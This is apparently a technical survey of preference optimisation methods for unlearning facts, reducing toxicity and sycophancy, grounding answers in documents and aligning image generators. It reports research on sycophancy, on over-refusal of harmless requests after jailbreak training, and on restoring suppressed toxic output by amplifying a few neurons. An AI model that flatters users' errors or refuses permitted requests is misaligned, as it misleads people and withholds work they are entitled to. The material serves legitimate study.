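| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

The methods are similar at first, but NPO's drift then slows so much that the exact stopping point matters far less.

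The proof covers a very simple case. The model is a logistic regression with two labels, the forget set has no more examples than the input has dimensions, and the inputs are almost perpendicular, so training on one example barely affects the others. There is no retain set. The distance in the theorem is the change in the model's scores on the forget examples, whereas catastrophic collapse is mainly damage to everything else. In a language model, the two are connected through shared parameters, but the theorem doesn't describe that connection. It supports the intuition about the weight, but the evidence that NPO preserves a language model has to come from experiments.

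### NPO on the fictitious authors

Of the methods Zhang and colleagues compared, only versions of NPO passed TOFU's 5% task, and only NPO with a retain loss passed the 10% task while keeping most of the model's utility. Its forget quality levelled off after several passes over the data instead of peaking and then collapsing.

The sample answers also look much better than gradient ascent's. The model answered correctly about George Washington and Jaime Vasquez. Asked the forgotten question about the occupations of Ji-Yeon Park's parents, it gave a fluent, false answer, a blacksmith and a midwife, as a retrained model might. But it also wrongly changed the author's name to Ji-Yeong, which later researchers treated as a sign of a wider problem.

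Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% task. Utility rose steadily with the weight, as expected. Forget quality also rose up to a weight of 2, then fell at 5. It rose even though the retain loss includes no data about the authors to be forgotten. The researchers suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. That would produce well-formed sentences with the wrong names and occupations, much like the retrained model's answers. At a weight of 5, the retain loss may outweigh the NPO loss.

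This explanation also fits their measurements of the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on the forget set, which grew explosively under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. A larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean better forgetting, because a model that outputs gibberish is far from both the original model and the retrained one. Some earlier methods had assumed otherwise and tried to make the divergence as large as possible.

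The researchers then increased the share of authors to forget:

| Share to forget | Weight of retain loss | Forget quality of NPO with retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | standard | above 0.05, the only method to pass |
| 50% | standard | about 0.001 |
| 50% | 5 | above 0.05 |
| 90% | 12 | above 0.05 |

Model utility stayed above 0.55 in both tuned runs. The tuning covered only NPO, so these runs don't show whether another method could also have passed with a heavier retain loss. Forget quality in this table is measured on questions about the 20 authors in the standard 10% task, so the 90% result doesn't directly test most of the 180 authors the model had to forget.

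Model utility can also hide a lot of damage. *Simplicity Prevails* reports a utility of 0.57 for NPO with a retain loss on the 5% task, against 0.62 before unlearning. The model didn't produce gibberish, but on questions about the fictitious authors it should remember, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47. The retrained model scored 0.97. Utility is a harmonic mean, and several of its components were only about 0.45 to begin with, so a large drop in one of the high ones barely lowers it.

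### Unequal starting points

*Simplicity Prevails*, whose authors include three of the researchers behind NPO, attributes some of NPO's remaining faults to the reference model. NPO's push weakens once an answer's probability has fallen far enough below its starting value, but the probabilities of some answers need to fall much further than others.

Suppose the reference model gives a memorised answer a log-probability of −2 and another answer −30, and a retrained model would give both −40. After each has fallen by 20, NPO's weight is 0.24 for both, because NPO compares each answer only with its own starting point. The memorised answer is now at −22, still far more likely than it should be, and the other is at −50, already too unlikely.

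The measurements on TOFU's 5% task follow this pattern. NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the half of the forget set with the longest answers, but 0.58 on the half with the shortest. On strongly memorised answers, it could fall almost to zero. NPO can remove too little and too much in the same run, which may explain why critics disagree about its main fault. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) calls it a variant of gradient ascent too weak to remove some of the unwanted knowledge, while other researchers worry that it removes too much.

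The second criticism in *Simplicity Prevails* is that NPO acts like gradient ascent at the start of training, because every weight is then 1. Much of the loss in utility happens during these early passes.

The proposed replacement, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses SimPO's per-token reward instead:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ( −(β / |y|) log π(y | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ is an optional margin that the researchers normally set to zero. The gradient weight becomes

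W′ = (1 / |y|) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

where q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. At the start of training on memorised answers, q is close to 1, so the weight is close to 1/|y|. A 20-token answer then gets three times the weight of a 60-token one, which shifts effort towards the short answers that NPO struggled with. Later, the weight falls as q falls, and an answer that was unlikely from the beginning gets a smaller push straight away.

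Beta has a different scale here. When q has dropped to 0.1, the second factor in W′ is 0.18 if beta is 1, but still 0.89 if beta is 0.1. A team that kept NPO's usual beta of 0.1 would therefore mostly be running gradient ascent with a correction for length.

SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the 5% task, compared with 0.79 for NPO, and a utility of 0.58, compared with 0.57. Forget quality is a p-value, and the difference between the two methods is smaller than these scores suggest. With 200 questions, they correspond to gaps between the unlearned and retrained models' truth-ratio distributions of about 4 percentage points for SimNPO and 6 for NPO, and both methods pass easily.

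The improvement is clearer on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books. The scores below measure how well each model answers questions about the texts.

| Model | News to forget | News to keep | Books to forget | Books to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62.9 | 54.3 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained | 33.3 | 53.8 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| NPO | 56.9 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 44.8 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 48.3 |

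On news, SimNPO removed more of the target knowledge than NPO and kept slightly more of the rest. On books, both methods removed all the target knowledge, including what a model could have answered without reading the books. SimNPO preserved twice as much other knowledge as NPO, but still lost over a quarter of what the original model had. Models unlearned with SimNPO also recovered less of the forgotten knowledge when researchers briefly retrained them on a fifth of TOFU's 5% forget set, especially when that fifth consisted of the shortest answers.

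### Weakening the push for each token

Wang and colleagues fix gradient ascent without using the DPO loss. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of p, divided by p, so a token's influence grows as its probability shrinks. They attribute excessive forgetting mainly to this 1/p factor, which they call inverse confidence. Their weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's log-probability by p^α, where the constant α controls how strongly the weight counteracts the factor.

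If alpha is 1 and the weight is treated as a constant, the push on a token's score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the token's probability is 0.5, and about 0.01 when it is 0.99 or 0.01. The push on each token therefore fades as the model unlearns it. NPO applies a single weight to the whole answer, so a few extremely unlikely tokens can reduce the push on tokens that are still very likely.

On TOFU's 5% task, the G-effect of weighted gradient ascent was much less negative on other data than on the forget set. Wang and colleagues liken the weighting to early stopping, and say that even plain gradient ascent can do more good than harm if it stops soon enough. They also conclude that every unlearning loss then in use damaged the model's overall performance, and that extra terms to protect other knowledge remain important. They aim to remove as much of the target knowledge as possible, whereas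 Zhang and colleagues aim to match a retrained model.

### Putting a chosen answer back

SimNPO and weighted gradient ascent control how strongly training lowers the probability of the unwanted answer, but neither trains the model to give a particular answer instead. The lost probability can therefore move to almost any other output, as in likelihood displacement. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* that this is why NPO often produces nonsense or gives answers about a person with a slightly different name.

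Their method, AltPO, restores the chosen answer, using one that is plausible but false. Before unlearning, the researchers give the model each question with its true answer and prompt it to write an answer with different facts. They sample five alternatives per question, pair each with the true answer, and run DPO with a retain loss. They make two passes over the data instead of ten, so the five pairs per question don't increase the amount of training.

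A normal sentence with an invented occupation is much closer to what the model already writes than a stock refusal is, so training has to change the model less. Jin and colleagues had also trained on invented facts, but without a retain loss.

The standard TOFU scores don't penalise gibberish on the forget set, so Mekala and colleagues added a measure called forget utility. GPT-4o mini judges whether each answer about a forgotten author is sensible and consistent with the question, even if it is false. The table shows their results for different losses on the 10% task with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

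| Loss | Chosen answer | Answer pushed down | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | none | true answer | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DPO | refusal | true answer | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | plausible falsehoods | true answer | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| AltPO, positive term only | plausible falsehoods | none | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| SFT | plausible falsehoods | none | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
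| SFT with gradient ascent | plausible falsehoods | true answer | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Training only on falsehoods gives coherent answers but leaves the forget quality near zero, so learning a new answer isn't enough to remove the old one. Only pushing down the true answer gives good forget quality but many bad answers. The preference loss, which does both, gives good forget quality and good answers. Replacing it with SFT and gradient ascent on the same data makes the answers much worse.

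The size of NPO's problem is uncertain. In their main results, Mekala and colleagues give NPO a forget utility of 0.20 on this task, instead of 0.52. Both figures are well below AltPO's, and NPO also scored lower on the 5% and 1% tasks. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that NPO can forget 10% of the authors, but in their comparison DPO with refusals passed as well. They searched for good settings for every method, which probably explains some of the difference.

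Nonsense answers, like refusals, can reveal whose data was deleted. A gibberish detector could distinguish NPO's answers from the retrained model's (p-value below 10⁻¹²), but could not distinguish AltPO's (p-value 0.92). However, the detector uses only the text, and AltPO still scored poorly on privacy in later tests by Dorna and colleagues, which used the model's probabilities.

AltPO also trains a model to give false answers. With one alternative per question, the model could learn to repeat that false answer confidently, and forget quality was only 0.06. Five alternatives raised forget quality to 0.74 and lowered the model's confidence in any one answer, but ten brought forget quality back down to 0.25. Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out low-confidence answers, or training the model afterwards to behave as the developer wants. They leave open whether a model should decline to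 answer or make something up, which hardly matters for a fictitious author. For a real person, NPO doesn't help much either, because the model may make up a false answer even though NPO doesn't supply one.

*CiPO* (2026), a more recent method, is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In these models, a fact may leak in the reasoning even if the final answer omits it. The chosen example is a fixed false answer with reasoning that leads to it. The rejected example is whatever the model currently writes, sampled again in each round so that training can respond to new leaks. The method uses SimPO's loss with an SFT term on the chosen answers. CiPO lacks NPO's main convenience, since someone has to supply the false reasoning and the model has to generate text between rounds.

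### NPO as a baseline

NPO was introduced as an alternative to DPO and gradient ascent, and researchers now use it as a baseline for their own methods. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses it to represent preference-based unlearning, alongside gradient ascent and a method that alters the model's internal representations. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), *Replay What Matters* and *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) include both NPO and DPO. In the last of these, DPO's chosen answer is a false description, and NPO is the same loss without the chosen answer. This comparison can isolate the effect of the chosen answer, as long as both methods are tuned equally carefully.

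The label "NPO" can be as ambiguous as "DPO". Zhang and colleagues use it for the loss on the forget set alone and write "NPO+RT" when they add a retain loss. In *Simplicity Prevails* and in Mekala and colleagues' work, "NPO" already includes the retain loss. On TOFU's 10% task, the model kept its utility with the retain loss but lost much of it without, so the two versions need separate labels.

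Tuning is the other problem NPO now shares with DPO as a baseline. The null-space paper runs baselines that have adjustable settings with the configuration recommended by the original papers or by the OpenUnlearning toolkit. This is a reasonable way to limit the computation a comparison needs, but Zhang and colleagues themselves had to raise the retain-loss weight to 5 and then 12 as the forget set grew. On a new model or a different kind of data, NPO with its published settings may be no better tuned than DPO was when NPO first outperformed it.

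## Toxic text and sycophancy: DPO used to remove a behaviour

Removing a behaviour is closer to DPO's original purpose than removing a fact. The same model can usually produce both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to a prompt, so researchers don't have to invent the chosen answer. Researchers have tried to use DPO to remove toxic text, such as insults and slurs, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The toxicity studies examined the internals of the trained models to see what DPO had changed, and the sycophancy study compared DPO with newer methods.

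### Pairs of ordinary and toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. The model is old and, at 355 million parameters, small enough to study neuron by neuron. They created 24,576 preference pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen answer was GPT-2's continuation when it picked the most probable token at every step. They generated the rejected answer with PPLM, which adjusts the model's hidden vectors as it writes so that a classifier rates the text as more toxic.

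The chosen answer was the reference model's own preferred continuation, so the model probably favoured it in nearly every pair from the start. DPO therefore didn't face the badly ordered pairs that Chen and colleagues found so hard to correct. The settings were also conventional, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, when the validation loss no longer improved.

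The researchers tested the model on 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text from language models, and scored its responses with an automated tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after DPO. General language ability hardly suffered. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.3, and the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped with the real ones about as much as before.

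Before DPO training, GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. Afterwards it wrote "work", but the swear word was still the third most likely completion.

### What changed inside GPT-2

Each layer of GPT-2 Medium contains 4,096 neurons, each with a key vector and a value vector. A neuron's activation is the inner product of its key vector and the current hidden vector, passed through a function called GELU. The neuron multiplies its value vector by this activation and adds the result to the hidden vector. A value vector that points towards the token vectors of swear words makes those words more likely whenever the neuron is active.

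To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's hidden vectors for about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or not. The probe was right 94% of the time, and its weights gave a direction representing toxicity. They looked for the value vectors closest to that direction, and several of these promoted swear words or insults.

DPO barely changed any of these vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means the same direction). But the toxic neurons became less active, because small changes in many earlier neurons added up to a consistent shift in the hidden vectors, which Lee and colleagues call an offset.

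An example with two-dimensional vectors shows how an offset can turn off a neuron without changing its weights. Suppose the key vector of a toxic neuron is (1, 0) and the hidden vector is (2, 3). The inner product is 2, and GELU turns this into an activation of 1.95, so the neuron adds almost twice its value vector. If earlier layers add (−3, 0), the hidden vector becomes (−1, 3), the inner product is −1, and the activation is −0.16, so the neuron subtracts a small fraction of its value vector instead.

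Most of the earlier value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, which GELU also explains. Most neurons are inactive at any moment, and GELU gives many of them a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a value vector's change by a negative activation reverses its direction, so the change contributes to the offset.

### Bypassed rather than removed

If DPO only steers the hidden vectors around the toxic neurons, it should be possible to bring the toxicity back without training. Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity direction and multiplied their key vectors by 10, so that the neurons respond much more strongly. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, and perplexity didn't get worse.

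This is good evidence that GPT-2 retained the capacity to produce toxic text after DPO, but weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed it. Making toxic neurons ten times more sensitive might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, and the researchers compared the edited model only with the unedited original. Applying the same edit to the original would have shown how much of the increase came from undoing DPO. The attack also requires access to the weights, so it doesn't show that a user could restore the behaviour by prompting alone.

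Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights changed so little because of the KL term in preference training. But the DPO loss contains no separate KL term. A low learning rate and about 1,500 updates would also keep the weights near their starting values. Supervised training on the same chosen answers, with the same settings, could have distinguished between these explanations.

A policy that keeps its toxic neurons but avoids activating them can still reach a low loss, so the result shouldn't count as a failure of DPO.

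### A second account, with many more neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether lower activation of toxic neurons explains the drop in toxicity. The team also includes Lee, and is not the one that proposed CPO. They ran DPO on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, using the pairs from the first study. They then applied activation patching, which sets chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explain DPO's effect, patching them should reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

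The table gives toxicity scores. They come from a different scoring tool, so they aren't comparable with those of the first study.

| Model | Before training | After DPO | Original with 256 most toxic neurons patched | Original with all toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
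| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral, and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues conclude that the earlier explanation was incomplete. They argue that DPO slightly shifts the activations of neurons throughout the model. Between 52% and 58% of neurons then contribute less to the toxicity direction and the rest contribute more, so the total contribution falls.

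They sort the neurons that contribute less into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative. Neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active, and those pointing away from it became more active.

Much of this apparent coordination follows from the definitions. The value vectors barely change, so a neuron that points towards toxicity can contribute less only if its activation falls. The four groups also cover every possible combination, so patching all of them keeps every change that reduced toxicity and discards every change that increased it, and a large drop is to be expected. Across all neurons, the researchers found almost no correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with toxicity, and they describe the shifts as largely random. The experiment does establish that the effect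 comes from very small contributions by many neurons.

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in toxicity after DPO to a few toxic neurons that no longer activate, while Yang and colleagues attribute it to the sum of small changes across the whole model. Their main experiments don't contradict each other, because seven neurons can be enough to produce toxic text when someone amplifies them, even if quieting those neurons accounts for little of DPO's effect. Patching with averages may also understate the role of toxic neurons, because a neuron that fires strongly just before a swear word can have an ordinary average activation.

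Both studies conclude that DPO bypasses the capacity for toxic text rather than removing it. Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities after DPO as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. That would make the masking more fragile than an offset around a few neurons, but they didn't test this by disturbing a DPO-trained model. Only GPT-2 Medium went through the experiment that restored toxicity, so the evidence for bypass in the three larger models is that their weights changed little. Neither study tested whether another training method would have removed the capacity, so bypassing may not be unique to DPO.

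### DPO against direct editing

Yang and colleagues also turned their explanation into a competing method that doesn't require training the language model. As the model generates text, the method selects the 55% of neurons most aligned with the toxicity direction within the groups. It lowers the activation of each neuron that points towards toxicity by 1% and raises the activation of each one that points away by 1%.

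| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity with editing | Word overlap after DPO | Word overlap with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The researchers report that editing outperforms DPO. Its toxicity results were clearly better on Mistral, better by a smaller margin on Gemma, and about the same on the other two models. Editing left perplexity almost unchanged, whereas DPO doubled Llama's. But word overlap with real Wikipedia text was lower with editing on every model.

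The comparison is uneven. DPO learned from the 24,576 pairs, while the editing method used a probe trained on more than half a million labelled comments. A version without the probe needed only five toxic and five neutral words, but at the same 55% setting it was less effective than DPO on all four models. The researchers added a KL penalty to DPO and set its strength for each model to preserve perplexity and word overlap, not to minimise toxicity. They seem to have chosen the editing settings using the same test scores they report.

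The preference pairs may have further disadvantaged DPO. GPT-2 generated them, and Yang and colleagues do not describe any new pairs for the larger models. If they reused the originals, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the continuations of a much weaker model, which could explain some of the rise in perplexity.

### Pairs against sycophancy

When a user asks a factual question and mentions a wrong answer they like, a model will often repeat that answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat this as inconsistency, since the model may well answer correctly when the user gives no opinion. They trained models to give the same answer in both cases, and used DPO as a baseline.

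Each multiple-choice question came in two versions. The clean version contained only the question. The wrapped version added a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A was wrong. From these they built a preference pair:

- The prompt was the wrapped question.
- The chosen answer was the model's own answer to the clean question.
- The rejected answer was the model's own answer to the wrapped question.

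Both answers come from the model being trained, and nobody has to write or label anything. But the method assumes that the model's answer to the clean question is good. If that answer is wrong, DPO trains the model towards the mistake.

The researchers compared DPO with two forms of consistency training. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from earlier work by Chua and others, is SFT on the chosen answers, with the wrapped question as the prompt. DPO uses the same data plus the rejected answers. Activation consistency training (ACT), their own method, uses no answers. It trains the model so that its hidden vectors for the wrapped question match those the original model had for the clean one, over the closing text that the two versions share.

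They trained on questions from three public datasets and tested on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The first four score columns show the percentage of cases in which each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The last three show the change in accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | BCT | ACT | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
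|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.5 |

DPO was by far the best method for reducing sycophancy on the smallest model. It helped a little on the three other Gemma models, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, it made sycophancy worse by 13 points. It did little harm to general accuracy on any model. Training on old data did far more. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for an earlier study, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

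Even the 72% on Gemma 2 2B leaves room for improvement. When the researchers copied the model's hidden vectors from the clean question into its processing of the wrapped one, the model avoided the user's answer 86% of the time. A model this weak will sometimes pick the user's answer through error rather than sycophancy, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

### Why DPO made Gemini more sycophantic

The table lists the models from most to least sycophantic before training. DPO's gains, in that order, were 23, 4, 5, 1.5 and −13 points. BCT's gains shrank much less, from 13 points to 3.

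The pairs may explain this. Irpan and colleagues don't mention keeping only the questions on which the two answers disagreed. Without that filter, a model that rarely gives in to the user will mostly produce pairs in which both answers pick the same option. If the two texts are identical, they cancel out in the loss and the pair has no effect. If the wording differs, DPO trains the model to prefer one phrasing of an answer to another, much as it did with pairs of two refusals, where likelihood displacement made the model less safe. BCT avoids this problem because it never trains the model to make an answer less likely.

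Another experiment by the same researchers fits this explanation. They trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. This time they kept only requests that the model refused in plain form and answered in disguised form, so every pair contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. On one benchmark, DPO cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 3.5%, about as well as BCT, which cut it to 2.9%. Both methods also made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. In one test, it answered 98% of these before training, 64% after DPO and 73% after BCT, though with only 105 prompts the difference between the two methods could be chance.

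The explanation is still a guess, because the five models come from three families and differ in many ways besides how sycophantic they are. An easy test would be to rerun DPO on only the sycophancy pairs that disagree.

### Whether the sycophancy baseline was fair

DPO had no data disadvantage against BCT, since both used the same questions and the same fresh answers from the model itself. This is better data than most DPO baselines get. The researchers tried several learning rates for every method and kept the run with the best balance of low sycophancy and accuracy on validation data. They describe no search over beta, but they did choose a loss weight for ACT that worked well across model sizes.

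The Gemini result suggests that the learning-rate search was too narrow for DPO. As the learning rate approaches zero, training leaves the model unchanged, so a wide enough search would include a run about as good as the model before DPO. The selected DPO run was much worse. Either the search didn't include a low enough rate, or the validation data were a poor guide to test performance. The reported error margins, about one point either way, account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so they don't show which explanation is right.

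Irpan and colleagues also tried NPO on the jailbreak task, without any data on safe behaviour. They couldn't get it to work despite a lot of tuning and left it out of their results. Dropping the chosen answer makes little sense here, because the model can generate a good one itself.

The test can't show whether any of the methods in the table taught the model to reject whatever the user suggests. The user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that did this would get a perfect score. Ordinary MMLU questions wouldn't reveal the fault either, because they contain no suggestion. Adding questions in which the user suggests the right answer would have been a simple way to check for it. DPO might be especially prone to this fault, because it directly lowers the probability of answers that agree with the user. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much of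 the prompt, and say that their checks for this weren't exhaustive.

### Answers with and without a source text

The same way of building pairs can serve the opposite goal, making a model rely more on its prompt. Many systems look up a document and give it to the model with the user's question. The model should answer from the document, but may instead use what it remembers from training. In *SSFO* (self-supervised faithfulness optimisation), Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the model answer each question twice, once with the document and once without. They used the first answer as the chosen one and the second as the rejected one, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, keeping the document in the prompt for both.

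About 800 such pairs were enough. The table compares the result with *Context-DPO* (2024), an earlier method that applies the standard DPO loss to about 5,000 generated pairs. In NQ-Swap, the documents contradict well-known facts, and the score is the percentage of answers that follow the document. In MemoTrap, the model has to write a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Context-DPO | SSFO | SSFO-λ |
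|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 73.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | MemoTrap | 73.6 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Swap | 79.4 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MemoTrap | 54.2 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Swap | 67.8 | 79.6 | 86.7 | 85.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MemoTrap | 34.3 | 33.2 | 37.2 | 46.9 |

SSFO and Context-DPO use the same loss, so the differences in their results must come from the pairs and the training settings. SSFO did better in five of the six rows with less than a fifth of the data. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the self-generated answers, which already match the model's style, so the model only has to learn faithfulness. SSFO also slightly raised Llama's score on a test of following complex instructions, from 2.54 to 2.70, while Context-DPO lowered it to 2.46.

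During training, both the chosen and rejected answers lost probability. Tang and colleagues consider this displacement benign because the chosen answers are imperfect mixtures of document and memory. On MemoTrap, the probability of the requested word rose as that of the memorised word fell, and the probabilities of other words hardly changed. For example, when the instructions were to end "If you want a thing done right, do it" with "right", probability moved from "yourself" to "right".

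Their variant SSFO-λ encourages displacement by multiplying the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number λ above 1. Suppose both answers have a log-ratio of −5 and beta is 0.1. The ordinary margin is zero. With λ at 1.5, it is 0.1 × (−5 + 7.5) = 0.25, so the loss falls even though the policy has made both answers less likely by the same factor. DPO-Positive changes the loss to discourage displacement. SSFO-λ improved most scores, but the researchers also examined the effect of λ on four of the benchmarks they used to compare methods, an advantage Context-DPO may not have had.

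NQ-Swap measures faithfulness to a document rather than truth, so a model scores well by repeating a false statement that the document contains. In the sycophancy test, a model is penalised for repeating a user's false statement. Training a model to resist its users' errors and still follow their documents would need preference pairs for both behaviours, and neither study trained on such a mixture.

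## Image generation: DPO without exact probabilities

Rafailov and colleagues suggested in 2023 that DPO could also train generative models other than language models. In a language model, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Most image generators have no such sum, so applying DPO to them requires an approximation. The resulting method, Diffusion-DPO, has become a standard baseline for images, and researchers have also used it to stop models from producing unsafe pictures.

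### Many paths to one image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer mixes an image with random noise,

x_t = √α_t × image + √(1 − α_t) × noise

where t is the noise level and α_t shrinks as t grows, so less of the image survives. A network sees the mixture and predicts the noise in it, and training lowers the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of perhaps 50 steps, guided by the prompt.

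A diffusion model can reach the same finished image through countless sequences of half-cleaned images. The probability of a single step is easy to compute, but the image's probability is the total over all of these sequences. A text has only one such sequence, its tokens in order. As *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains, this makes the log-ratio easy to compute for a language model and intractable for a diffusion model.

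### From probabilities to prediction errors

Wallace and others found a way round this in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The derivation also appears in the work of Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Assign the reward to the whole path from noise to image. The DPO derivation then works as before, with the log-ratio of a path in place of the log-ratio of an answer. The dataset contains only finished images, so the loss has to average over the paths that could have led to each one.
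2. Move this average outside the logistic loss. The function −log σ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the move can only raise the loss, and training minimises an upper bound.
3. Replace the model's own paths, which are hard to recover from a finished image, with paths made by adding noise to that image.
4. Split the path's log-ratio into one term per step. Each term reduces to a difference between two squared prediction errors, and a randomly chosen step can stand in for the full sum.

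Swapping the paths is an approximation, so the final loss isn't strictly an upper bound on the true one. It is

loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = B × [ (E_ref(chosen) − E(chosen)) − (E_ref(rejected) − E(rejected)) ]

where E is the policy's squared error in predicting the noise and E_ref is the reference model's. B is beta times the number of steps times a weight for the noise level, which developers often treat as a constant. The loss falls when the policy gets better than the reference model at removing noise from the chosen image, or worse at removing it from the rejected one. A smaller error corresponds to a higher probability.

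The loss has the same gap as in text, because only the difference between the two changes matters. With B at 100, these two policies have the same loss:

| | Start | Chosen error down, rejected up | Both errors up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on chosen image | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.205 |
| Error on rejected image | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction from the image to the noise) instead of the noise itself. Flow-DPO adapts DPO to these models by replacing the noise error in the loss with the velocity error, and the rest of the loss keeps its form. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which uses DPO to colour old photographs, describes this adaptation.

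### Votes on images

The usual training data comes from Pick-a-Pic, a website where people type a prompt, compare the images it produces, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Like Diffusion-DPO, *ToPO* (2026) drops the ties, which make up about 12% of the dataset's second version, leaving 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. The standard models to train on this data are Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL.

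Later comparisons mostly use automatic judges to score the images. The table gives average scores from ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, for prompts from the HPS v2 benchmark. The first two rows come from *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and the third from *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025).

| Model | Untrained | Diffusion-DPO | SFT |
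|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| SDXL | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| SDXL, third row's source | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Diffusion-DPO improved both models, but on the older one, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SFT improved the score about three times as much. This is probably because of where the images came from. According to *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Pick-a-Pic's images came from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a beta version of SDXL. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 can improve a lot by imitating these better models, but SDXL has little to learn from its own beta.

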